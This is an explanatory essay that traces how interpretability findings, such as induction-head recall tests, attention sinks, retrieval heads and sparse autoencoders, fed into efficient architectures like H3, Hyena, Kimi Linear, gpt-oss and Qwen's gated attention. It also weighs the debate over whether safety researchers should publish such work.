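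In 2022, state-space models did well on audio and time series but were clearly worse than transformers on text. Researchers measure this gap in perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as one choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

### How H3 used the tests

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for what attention could do that state-space models could not. They trained two-layer models on two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a special marker appears somewhere in a string of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model must produce the token that followed the marker the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then a single key, "a", and must answer "2".

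Attention solved both tasks and existing state-space models failed. Fu and colleagues concluded that the existing models lacked two abilities: remembering a token that follows a particular event, and comparing tokens across the sequence. They then built a layer, H3, to provide both. It computes queries Q, keys K and values V as attention does, but combines them with two state-space models:

output = Q × memory(shift(K) × V)

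The shift is a state-space model that delays its input, here by one token. The memory is a second state-space model, which can hold information for the rest of the text. Both multiplications are entry by entry. The table below traces the key "a" through a simplified version of the construction, in which letters have a value of 0 and the memory is a running sum.

| Token | a | 2 | c | 4 | b | 3 | d | 1 | a |
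|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K (is this token "a"?) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| shift(K) (was the last token "a"?) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| shift(K) × V | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| memory | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Q (is this token "a"?) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

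Like the first head in the induction circuit, the shift gives each token information about what came before it. Fu and colleagues also sketch how two layers of attention would solve the recall task, and they say Olsson and colleagues' construction inspired the sketch. Fu and colleagues' H3 construction uses a separate head for each key, so more keys would require more heads.

They then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. "Gated State Spaces" and S4D are the two earlier state-space designs.

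| Model | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

H3 on its own nearly matched the transformer, which suggests that the tests measured something important. They were imperfect predictors, since S4D did better than Gated State Spaces on both tests but worse on real text.

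The last column weakens the case for H3's design. With two attention layers, H3 beat the transformer by a full point, but Gated State Spaces, which had failed both tests, did nearly as well. H3's lead over Gated State Spaces fell from 3.0 points to 0.2. Whether the other layers can do recall seems to matter much less once a model has a little attention.

Fu and colleagues trained hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest had a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large public collection of text, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, an open transformer of the same size. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated 1,240 tokens per second after a prompt of 1,536 tokens, 2.4 times as many as a comparable transformer. After a prompt of 512 tokens, it generated about 1.5 times as many.

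Some of the speed came from work that had little to do with interpretability. State-space models had been slower than transformers on real hardware despite needing fewer operations, so Fu and colleagues wrote FlashConv, a new program for the Fourier transform. It speeds up any state-space model, whether or not the model can do recall.

### Hyena and a harder version of the test

The Hyena design that the LessWrong commenter proposed came from an overlapping group. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) write that they grounded their test tasks in mechanistic interpretability, and they call recall and induction "mechanistic interpretability benchmarks". They used these and similar tasks to identify three properties of attention worth copying: its operation depends on the input, its parameter count does not grow with the length of the text, and it can connect any two tokens,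 however far apart.

Hyena alternates two operations that require little compute: a weighted sum over all past tokens and a multiplication by a vector computed from the input. H3 does this twice, and Hyena can do it any number of times. A small neural network generates the weights for the sums, so a longer text does not need more parameters.

Poli and colleagues made associative recall harder by using longer sequences and a larger vocabulary. At 131,000 tokens, Hyena's accuracy was 97.2% and H3's was 0.6%. On real text, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters came within 0.1 of a transformer's perplexity with roughly 20% less training computation. It ran 100 times as fast as an optimised form of attention on sequences of 64,000 tokens, but had no speed advantage below about 4,000.

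They also found that models ranked in the same order on the artificial tasks as on the Pile. This made the tests attractive to other designers, who could try an idea on a tiny model before paying to train a large one.

### Where the early recall tests misled

Several of the same researchers soon found that H3, Hyena and similar designs still trailed attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) reported this in *Zoology* after training 17 language models with five architectures. Their co-authors included Poli and Christopher Ré, a senior author on H3 and Hyena.

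To locate the gap, they sorted the tokens in the Pile by whether predicting them required recall. They counted a token as a recall case if it completed a pair of tokens that had appeared earlier in the same text but no more than 1,250 times in the training data, so the model was unlikely to have memorised the pair. These cases made up 6.4% of tokens but accounted for 82% of the average gap. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters did better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

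The artificial tests had missed this because they were too easy. They used a small vocabulary, and each sequence contained only one question, always in the same place. Predicting real text often requires several recalls at different distances. Arora and colleagues give the example of a text that explains "Hakuna Matata" and then repeats the phrase and its meaning. The model has to look back 10 tokens to predict one word and 9 to predict another.

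H3 and Hyena mix tokens using weights that depend on the distance between tokens and are fixed after training. A weight for tokens exactly 10 apart doesn't help with a match 9 tokens away. To cover more distances, the model needs longer activations, and Arora and colleagues proved that the required length grows with the length of the text. Attention doesn't have this problem because it finds matches by content, at any distance.

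The Zoology paper proposed a harder test, multi-query associative recall, with many questions per sequence at varying distances. One of the small repairs it tested, adding attention only at tokens that completed a repeated pair, closed 97.4% of the gap to full attention while compute still grew more slowly than the square of the sequence length.

Arora and colleagues did not need to look inside a model to find this gap. They compared predictions on real text, which anyone with access to the models' output probabilities could do, and then explained the result with mathematics. They do credit interpretability with making the recall task popular. They say designers adopted it because earlier work, including Anthropic's study by Olsson and colleagues, had argued that recall predicts in-context learning. But they trace the task itself back through neural-network research from 2014 and 2016 to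 work on associative memory in 1969 and 1982, and Fu and colleagues cite the 2016 paper as their source for it.

The next design in the line, Based, dropped the long fixed-weight sums. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) describes it as a combination of linear attention and ordinary attention restricted to a short window of recent tokens. Linear attention adds the product of each key and value to a table of fixed size and reads from the table with each new query. A larger table or window improves recall but uses more memory, so a designer can choose the balance between the two. With 1.3 billion parameters, Based generated text up to 24 times as fast as a transformer with optimised attention.

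Linear attention had existed since at least 2020, before Anthropic studied induction heads. The tests of recall helped show how much memory linear attention needed.

### The forum debate over H3

H3 had worried some safety researchers, and according to Lawrence Chan it was one of the reasons that he and Marius Hobbhahn wrote their 2023 post on publishing. Later that year another LessWrong post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, presented H3 as a real example of a danger that had until then been mostly theoretical. It also named Hyena and quoted a line in which its designers thanked interpretability researchers for inspiration. (The acknowledgments in the April 2023 draft of Hyena do not contain that line, though the paper's text gives similar credit.)

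The post argued that understanding a system can lead to improvements in it, and that H3 was therefore a reason to take the risks of publishing more seriously. It did not claim that H3 was a major advance, and called it unlikely that this type of architecture would become the state of the art.

Chan objected that researchers had credited interpretability with improvements before, but that none, as far as he knew, had contributed to state-of-the-art models or persisted as models grew. He cited the Bitter Lesson, the argument that added structure eventually loses to scale. When another commenter asked for exceptions other than attention, the reply listed residual connections, better encodings of position, and layer normalisation, which keeps activations at a stable size. These exceptions matter because they are central parts of today's models, but nobody in the exchange said that interpretability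 had produced them.

He did not conclude that everything was safe to publish, because a single paper could matter a great deal, as he and Hobbhahn had argued. But he thought H3 should hardly change anyone's mind in either direction.

Another commenter blamed Anthropic's choice to study how transformers work in general, expecting such research to yield mostly capability gains because those are easier to find than safety gains. The commenter recommended studying models' values instead. One reply countered that if there are already many easy ways to improve capabilities, one more may matter little, while a single workable idea for a hard safety problem could matter a lot. The reply makes sense for H3, since designers had other ways to make models more efficient.

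### Hybrid models in 2025 and 2026

Chan's objection was reasonable in 2023. Since then, models that replace most of their attention have become much larger and better.

The clearest example comes from Moonshot, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2025) describes a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, that combines full attention with a form of linear attention called Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). The paper reports that the model beat an otherwise identical one with full attention on every task tested, reduced the key–value cache by up to 75%, and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. These are Moonshot's own measurements, but it released the weights and the code for the new layer, so others can check them.

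Moonshot then used the KDA layer in Kimi K3, a much larger model released in 2026. Three of every four attention layers in K3 use KDA, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Moonshot says K3's changes to architecture, data and training together made its training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, but does not say how much of that gain came from KDA. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka describes K3 as a frontier-level model and notes other design choices it inherited from Kimi Linear.

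Other developers use related layers. The technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with the same three-to-one mixture and mentions that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses Gated DeltaNet, the layer that Moonshot extended to make KDA.

The forum post's expectation that this type of architecture would not become state of the art therefore looks mistaken, at least if that type includes any design that replaces most attention with a fixed-size memory. The narrower claim that no advance *due to interpretability* has reached such models depends on where KDA came from.

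SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, traces KDA from linear attention through DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, and does not include H3 or Hyena in that lineage. Each step changes how the model updates its table of keys and values. Suppose the table holds 3 under some key, and the text now gives the value 5 for the same key. Plain linear attention adds the two and stores 8. DeltaNet looks up the old value and adds only the difference, 2, so the table holds 5. Gated DeltaNet also lets old entries fade, at one rate for each head, and KDA sets a separate rate for each row of the table.

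These changes are meant to make a small memory more accurate, and designers still measure them with recall tests. Moonshot's team tested KDA on associative recall, where it scored perfectly at lengths of up to 2,048 tokens while Mamba2, a state-space model, failed. The team also said it kept some full attention partly because a fixed-size memory is weak at retrieval. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) compares DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2 on multi-query associative recall, the test from *Zoology*, and on a task modelled on induction heads.

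The weakness these tests detect persists. In *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026), every model that combined a fixed-size memory with some attention did substantially better at retrieval than the same model without attention. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports tests in which a model has to find a fact hidden in a long text. In one condition of a harder version, with about 2,000 tokens of text, a model with ordinary attention scored 69% and one with KDA scored 5%. In another condition of the same test, they scored 99% and 97%, so the size of the weakness depends heavily on the details of the test.

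### A borrowed test and a new design

A developer that uses a recall test has borrowed a way to find faults, but the fix may come from elsewhere. The AliceAI team, for example, chose KDA over Gated DeltaNet after training models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* attributes the choice to these and similar benchmark results. A team with enough computing power to compare designs at that scale needs a small artificial task less, although the layer's inventors may have relied on one.

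The practice of keeping a few attention layers has an even weaker link to induction heads. Before H3, Mehta and colleagues combined Gated State Spaces with attention, and their hybrid scored within 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid. Designers could see that the mixture worked before *Zoology* identified recall as the reason. That explanation presumably gave developers more confidence that the mixture would keep working in larger models.

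H3 is the best example of a design that interpretability helped produce. Fu and colleagues took one of their two tasks, and their reason for caring about both, from Anthropic's study, and they built the H3 layer specifically to pass those tasks. Without that study they might still have tried associative recall, which was well known, but they would have had less reason to think it mattered for language. A plausible guess is that interpretability saved them some months of searching.

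Part of H3 may survive in current models. Its shift amounts to a short convolution, a weighted sum over the last few tokens. Hyena also includes a short convolution, as do most DeltaNet-type layers, including KDA. These convolutions could derive from the induction circuit through H3, which was built to imitate it. But short convolutions are among the oldest parts in deep learning, and an engineer who had never heard of induction heads could have added one to give each token some information about its neighbours.

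## Attention sinks, retrieval heads and cheaper long-context models

Even the hybrid designs keep some ordinary attention, so developers have also tried to make attention more efficient and more stable on long texts. Research on what attention heads do has helped. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token of a text, whatever it is, while only a few retrieve facts from much earlier in the text. OpenAI and Alibaba have since released models with components that address this focus on the first token. But much of this research came from people who wanted to run models cheaply, and it's debatable how much of it counts as interpretability.

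### Why heads attend to the first token

An attention head scores how well each token's key matches the current query, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights:

weightᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(xₙ))

Here xᵢ is the score of token i. The weights always add up to one, so a head cannot give every token zero weight. Suppose a head links pronouns to names and the current token is a comma. No earlier token is relevant, but the head still has to distribute its weight among them and add the resulting mixture to the comma's activation. If there are three tokens and all score 0, each receives a weight of 1/3.

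Models learn to put this surplus weight on particular tokens, usually the first. Xiao, Tian and colleagues named these tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They averaged the attention scores in Meta's Llama-2-7B over 256 sentences and found that beyond the first two layers, the heads attended heavily to the first token. They argue that training can easily turn the first token into a sink because every later token can attend to it.

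A designer can instead let a head attend to nothing, by adding a term to the denominator:

weightᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^b + e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(xₙ))

The head learns the number b during training. If b = 3, then e^b ≈ 20.1, and three tokens with a score of 0 each receive 1/23.1 of the attention, or about 0.04. Together they receive 0.13, and the remaining 0.87 is not assigned to any token. If one of the three is a good match and scores 8, it still receives 0.99.

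Evan Miller had already proposed a simpler version in a 2023 web post, "Attention is off by one". He added 1 to the denominator, which is the same as fixing b at 0. In the example, each token would then receive 1/4.

### Very large activations

Attention sinks occur together with massive activations, which are a few numbers in a model's activations that are thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. At one layer of LLaMA2-7B, a short text produced about 40,000 numbers, with a median size of 0.2. At most four were massive, and the largest was about 2,600. The massive ones occurred at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

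When Sun and colleagues set these four numbers to zero, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%, and its perplexity became infinite. When they replaced the numbers with their average values over many texts, almost nothing changed. The model therefore depends on the numbers as constants that carry hardly any information about the particular text. In later layers, the tokens that hold them attract most of the attention, which adds a roughly constant amount to each head's output. Sun and colleagues also trained models with extra keys and values designed to supply this constant, which did not develop massive activations.

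Such large numbers cause practical problems. In Google's Gemma 3, they exceeded the limit of a common 16-bit number format, about 65,500, and became infinite, according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025). They also make quantisation, which saves memory by rounding numbers to a coarse scale, less accurate. If an 8-bit scale with about 250 evenly spaced steps has to run from -2,600 to 2,600, the steps are about 20 apart, and a typical value of 0.2 rounds to zero.

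### StreamingLLM

Xiao and colleagues came across attention sinks while trying to keep a chatbot running through very long conversations. The key–value cache takes up more memory as a conversation grows, and models also perform worse on texts longer than those they were trained on. Keeping only the most recent tokens in the cache limits its size, but this method fails as soon as the first tokens drop out.

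| What Llama-2-13B kept in its cache | Perplexity on a long book |
|---|---|
| The last 1,024 tokens | 5,158 |
| The first 4 tokens and the last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks in place of the first 4 tokens, and the last 1,020 | 5.60 |

The line breaks worked nearly as well as the original words, so the tokens' position matters, not their meaning. The softmax formula shows why removing the sink tokens does so much damage. Suppose a sink scores 5 and ten recent tokens each score 0. The recent tokens together receive 10/(e^5 + 10), or about 6% of the weight. Without the sink they receive all of it, so the head adds about 16 times as much of their values to its output.

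Xiao and colleagues called their fix StreamingLLM. It keeps the first four tokens and the recent ones, and it requires no further training. With it, models from four families processed more than 4 million tokens with stable perplexity. It was up to 22 times faster per token than the only other method of acceptable quality, which recomputes the keys and values of all recent tokens at every step. The plain window is also fast, but it produces nonsense. When Llama-2-70B-Chat answered a continuous stream of easy science questions, it got 91% right with StreamingLLM and 0.1% with the plain window.

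StreamingLLM lets a model write fluently after 4 million tokens, but the model cannot answer a question about anything that has left the cache.

Xiao and colleagues report that several widely used programs for running language models have adopted the method, including Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Hugging Face's Transformers. Competing companies can use the same programs, so the benefit was available to all of them at once.

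Xiao and colleagues also trained three small models from scratch to see whether a different design would make the extra tokens unnecessary. The model with Miller's fixed term still depended on the first few ordinary tokens. The model trained with a special learned token at the start of every text needed only that token and the recent ones. They recommended that developers train future models with such a token.

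### OpenAI's sink term

In August 2025, OpenAI released two models with public weights, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned term in the softmax denominator of every attention head, "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks", and credits Miller and the StreamingLLM paper. The larger model has 36 layers with 64 heads each, so these terms add 2,304 parameters to a model with 117 billion.

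The term works like b in the formula above. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that after the softmax, the model discards the sink's share of the weight and does not scale up the rest. The paper's method is also an example of a later use for safety. It adds trainable gates to attention, including one on gpt-oss's sink, to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read.

OpenAI's description of the architecture does not compare the model with and without the learned term, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it helps. The rest of the design suggests a reason for including it. Every other layer of gpt-oss attends only to the most recent 128 tokens, so the first token soon falls outside the window in those layers, as it did with the plain window that failed in Xiao and colleagues' test. The learned term gives the heads a sink that is always available.

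The term may not completely replace the first token. It absorbs attention weight but has no value vector, so it cannot add the constant that Sun and colleagues found in attention outputs. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) therefore hypothesizes that gpt-oss still relies on massive activations at the first token to add this constant.

This is a well-documented case of one developer using research that a competitor helped produce. Researchers at Meta co-wrote the StreamingLLM paper, and OpenAI credited it in the model card for a released model. The idea was easy to transfer because OpenAI needed no weights or code from Meta, only the knowledge that attention heads need somewhere to put unused attention. But Miller's post contained much of the same idea, and the model card doesn't show which influenced OpenAI more.

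### Qwen's gated attention

Alibaba's Qwen team found another way to get rid of sinks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 ways of adding a gate, a learned multiplier, to attention. The best one multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token:

gated output = output × σ(xW)

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

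Here x is the current token's activation after rescaling, and W is a learned matrix. If an entry of xW is −3, the gate is about 0.05 and removes 95% of the corresponding output. The head's attention weights still add up to one, but the head can now contribute almost nothing, regardless of which tokens it attends to.

The table gives results for models with 15 billion parameters, each trained on 400 billion tokens. MMLU tests general knowledge, and the last column gives the largest activation in each layer, averaged across layers.

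| Design | Perplexity | MMLU | Attention on first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 58.8 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Separate gate for each head | 5.761 | 60.8 | 4.8% | 94 |
| One gate shared by all heads | 5.801 | 60.1 | 30.1% | 286 |
| Gate on the values, before the heads mix them | 5.820 | 59.2 | 29.7% | 125 |
| Separate gates that cannot go below 0.5 | 5.900 | 60.1 | 45.1% | 892 |

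The extra parameters do not explain the improvement. The best gate adds about 200 million parameters, but adding 400 million to another part of the model lowered perplexity only to 5.964. A smaller gate, with one value per head, lowered it to 5.792 with 1.6 million extra parameters. Gating slowed the models by less than 2%.

Removing the sink doesn't explain most of the improvement either. Gates that could not go below 0.5 left the sink almost intact but still achieved 48% of the best gate's reduction in perplexity. The shared gate achieved 85% of that reduction with 30% of attention still on the first token. Qiu and colleagues credit two effects. The first is "introducing non-linearity upon the low-rank mapping in the softmax attention". In ordinary attention, two matrices transform the values one after the other, which can do no more than a single matrix could. A gate between them allows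 the model to compute more. The second effect is that most gate values are close to zero and depend on the current token, which filters out irrelevant context.

Sinks may matter more for long texts. Before Qiu and colleagues extended their models' context, the gated model scored 79.8 at 32,000 tokens on RULER, a long-context benchmark, and the ungated one scored 79.5. After the extension to 128,000 tokens, the scores were 58.8 and 31.7. The researchers suggest that the ungated model depended on sinks, which could not adapt when the extension changed how the model encodes positions, but they acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation.

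Gating also made training more stable. At a high learning rate, an ungated model with 1.7 billion parameters failed to train, while the gated version did better than at the normal rate. Qiu and colleagues think smaller activations may have reduced rounding errors.

The gate did not come from research on sinks. Neural networks have used gates since at least 1997, and in 2023 Bondarenko and colleagues gated attention in smaller models to make them easier to quantise. The Qwen team became interested after it simplified another group's design for choosing between attention experts and found that the gate alone kept much of the benefit. The team then drew on the research on sinks for something to measure and a possible explanation for the long-context results.

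Alibaba soon used the gate in its products. Qiu and colleagues confirm in the published version of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* that Qwen3-Next includes it, and Alibaba Cloud says the gate improves numerical stability through its effect on sinks and massive activations. The largest Qwen3.5 model has 15 attention layers and 45 Gated DeltaNet layers, according to Raschka's *gated attention*. The team kept this combination through Qwen3.8, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an early preview of Qwen4, combines Gated DeltaNet with a new sparse attention that uses a small index to select the important parts of the context.

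The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. Alibaba Cloud quotes the selection committee as writing that "we expect this idea to be widely adopted" and praising the team for sharing work that required industrial-scale computing. The results of that computing are much of what a rival gains. The gate takes only a few lines of code, but a smaller company could hardly afford to train dozens of large models to find out where to put it. The paper also reports what did not work, such as gates on the keys, which left perplexity almost unchanged at 6.016.

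### Retrieval heads

StreamingLLM discards the middle of a long text. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identified the attention heads that need this discarded text. The researchers used a test called needle in a haystack, in which they hid a sentence, the needle, in a long, unrelated text and asked the model a question that only the needle answers. As the model wrote its answer, they checked which heads put their greatest attention weight on the token being copied. A head that did this for 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scored 0.9.

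Wu and colleagues call heads with an average score above 0.1 retrieval heads. Only about 3% to 6% of heads qualified, in models from four families. Disabling the top 50, about 5% of a model's heads, cut every model's accuracy on the test to below 50%, while disabling 50 random heads did much less damage. The models still wrote fluently but made up answers. They also did worse at answering questions about news articles and at step-by-step reasoning, where a model has to look back at the question. When a model with all its heads enabled made up an answer, its retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token, the attention sink.

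Fine-tuned models used nearly the same retrieval heads as the models they came from, with a correlation above 0.8 between the heads' scores. Between model families, the correlation was below 0.1. A company that fine-tunes a public model can therefore reuse a published list of its retrieval heads, while a rival with its own model has to repeat the search. The search takes little compute, at about 600 short tests per model.

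Wu and colleagues present their work as mechanistic interpretability and name Anthropic's induction heads as an important inspiration. They also saw a commercial use for their findings in reducing the memory that long texts require. Llama 2 7B's key-value cache for a text of 100,000 tokens takes more than 50 gigabytes, and they suggested discarding most of it for all heads except the retrieval heads.

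### DuoAttention

Guangxuan Xiao, the lead author of the StreamingLLM paper, also co-wrote the retrieval-head paper and then combined the two ideas. *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the full cache for retrieval heads and only the sinks and the most recent tokens for all other heads.

Take a layer with 32 heads and a text of 100,000 tokens. With full attention, the layer stores 32 × 100,000 = 3.2 million pairs of keys and values. If 8 heads keep everything and the other 24 keep 64 early tokens and 256 recent ones, it stores

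8 × 100,000 + 24 × 320 = 807,680

or about a quarter as many.

To choose the heads, Xiao and colleagues gave each one a number α between 0 and 1:

output = α × (full attention) + (1 − α) × (sinks and recent tokens only)

DuoAttention hid ten random passwords in long texts and adjusted only the α values. The loss penalised any change in the model's final activations while it recalled the passwords, and also pushed every α towards zero. Heads that kept a high α got the full cache. The search took several hours on eight GPUs. It worked much better than choosing heads by their attention patterns, as earlier compression methods had done. DuoAttention therefore used the interpretability finding but replaced the method of measuring it.

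| | Llama-2-7B, 25% of heads with full cache | Llama-3-8B, 50% of heads with full cache |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in memory | up to 2.55 times | up to 1.67 times |
| Speed when writing | up to 2.18 times | up to 1.50 times |
| Speed when reading the prompt | up to 1.73 times | up to 1.63 times |

On a programming benchmark, halving Llama-3-70B's cache with DuoAttention lowered its score only from 47.9% to 47.1%. With StreamingLLM, which used the same amount of memory as DuoAttention, the model scored 5.6%.

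In the paper, Llama-3-8B could handle 3.3 million tokens on a single GPU, 6.4 times as many as with a standard setup. Much of that gain came from quantisation, because storing the cache in 4 bits instead of 16 can by itself make it four times smaller.

Xiao and colleagues released their code, but they tested DuoAttention on public models in a laboratory and do not report that any company has deployed it. It would also save less memory in newer architectures. In the largest Qwen3.5 model, only a quarter of the layers have a cache that grows with the text, so halving that cache would save an eighth, rather than half, of the cache memory that a model with attention in every layer would need.

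Other researchers are trying to improve retrieval heads themselves. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses Wu and colleagues' score to find the heads and then optimises them for long-context work. If this succeeds, it would improve the model's long-context performance, whereas DuoAttention only tries to match the original model more efficiently.

### How the definition changes the verdict

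If interpretability means any analysis of a model's internals, competing developers clearly gained from published work. Research on attention sinks made streaming practical and led to a part of gpt-oss. Potts uses this broad sense when he counts the study of sinks as interpretability. Zhang and colleagues use the stricter label "mechanistic interpretability" for their survey, but the methods they list include "magnitude analysis", which could cover a search for unusually large activations.

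If interpretability means only structured methods such as circuits and sparse autoencoders, most of these gains did not come from it. Xiao and colleagues found sinks by plotting attention scores and testing the effect of removing tokens from the cache. Circuit-level explanations came later. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in a model with 124 million parameters and shows that removing one set of constants, the query bias, greatly weakens it. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations to a single number in the input to one MLP, and wrote that the mechanism had been poorly understood. OpenAI and Alibaba had already released their models by then. Their engineers needed to know that sinks existed and what happened without them, but not how they form.

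Retrieval heads are the strongest case under the narrow definition, because Wu and colleagues identified specific components, tested them by disabling them, and built on earlier circuit research. Their work led to DuoAttention, which has good laboratory results but no documented use in a product. The gain under the narrow definition is therefore modest, and the gains that reached released models count only under the broad definition.

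Rivals might also have found sinks without the StreamingLLM paper. Xiao and colleagues note that quantisation researchers had made a similar observation, which led to Miller's proposal. The DuoAttention paper credits a second group, Han and colleagues, with the pattern of attending only to the first and most recent tokens, which they also published in 2023. Because several groups were so close to the same idea, any one paper probably saved its readers only a little time.

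The limits on publishing that Soares and others proposed were meant for safety researchers, so they would have prevented little of this. Researchers developed StreamingLLM and DuoAttention to make models cheaper, so they had no reason to withhold the work. The clearest link to a safety-minded developer is Anthropic's paper on induction heads, which inspired Wu and colleagues two years later. Nanda thought authors could not be expected to trace such indirect effects, and in 2022 Anthropic could hardly have predicted that its study of pattern copying would help others shrink a model's cache.

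## Sparse autoencoders and steering tested against simpler methods

Unlike much of the work on attention, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) count as interpretability under any definition, and much of the field has focused on them. A rival gains from published SAE research only if SAEs do something better or more efficiently than the methods it already has. Teams at Stanford and Google DeepMind tested this in early 2025, and simpler methods performed better both times. Researchers have since found better ways to steer with SAEs, but prompting still works better. The probe, an older and much simpler tool, is the one that reached a major product.

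### How AxBench tests a method

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora, Potts and colleagues (2025) ran twelve methods on each of two tasks. (This Wu is not the lead author of the retrieval-head study.) They used the instruction-following versions of two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have 2 and 9 billion parameters. Google DeepMind had already released SAEs for both models as Gemma Scope.

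The researchers chose two layers in each model and, for each layer, drew 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features with labels written by a language model. Every concept came from the label of an SAE feature, which should have favoured SAEs. Most of the other methods learn from examples, so the researchers generated 144 texts for each concept, half of which contained it. Each text cost less than $0.00006, or less than one cent per concept.

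In the detection task, a method must decide whether a text contains the concept. Some of the test texts use a related word in a different sense. For a concept about rivers, for example, a text might mention a savings bank. The score is the probability that the method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

In the steering task, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method tries to work the concept into the answer. Another language model then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three things: how well it includes the concept (c), whether it follows the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

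score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points gets an overall score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any of the three is zero, the overall score is 0, so a method can't score well by making the model write "Golden Gate Bridge" over and over. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions, then scored the best strength on five other instructions.

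### Prompting came first and SAEs near the bottom

The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt written by a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, which trains a small change to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
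| ReFT-r1, a single direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between two average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as SAEs on steering. On detection, SAE features did worse than a classifier that only counts words, although that classifier probably benefited from recurring word choices in the texts, which a language model wrote.

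Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one. SAE steering stayed at about 0.16 or 0.17, and ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues designed, fell slightly. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but larger models generally follow instructions better, so a developer with a much larger model would probably have even less reason to replace prompting with either method.

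The probe was among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering. Using the labelled texts to choose SAE features also raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. A direction that tracks a concept doesn't necessarily make the model write about it.

The benchmark also puts SAEs in particular at a disadvantage because it relies on Neuronpedia's automatic labels, which often describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. If a label is wrong, the SAE loses points for failing to produce a concept that its feature never represented. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and accept that it explains part of the SAEs' poor result.

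### Choosing better features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argued that earlier work had steered with the wrong features. Researchers usually choose a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The paper distinguished input features, which respond to certain words in the text, from output features, which make the model write certain words. It found that few features do both. Input features are common in a model's early layers and output features in its later ones.

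One feature in an early layer responded strongly to the word "primary". Strengthening it made the model write "school school school", as if it had just read "primary". A feature for hair in a later layer hardly responded to the word itself but steered the model's output well. When it was strengthened, the model continued "She saw" by describing a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

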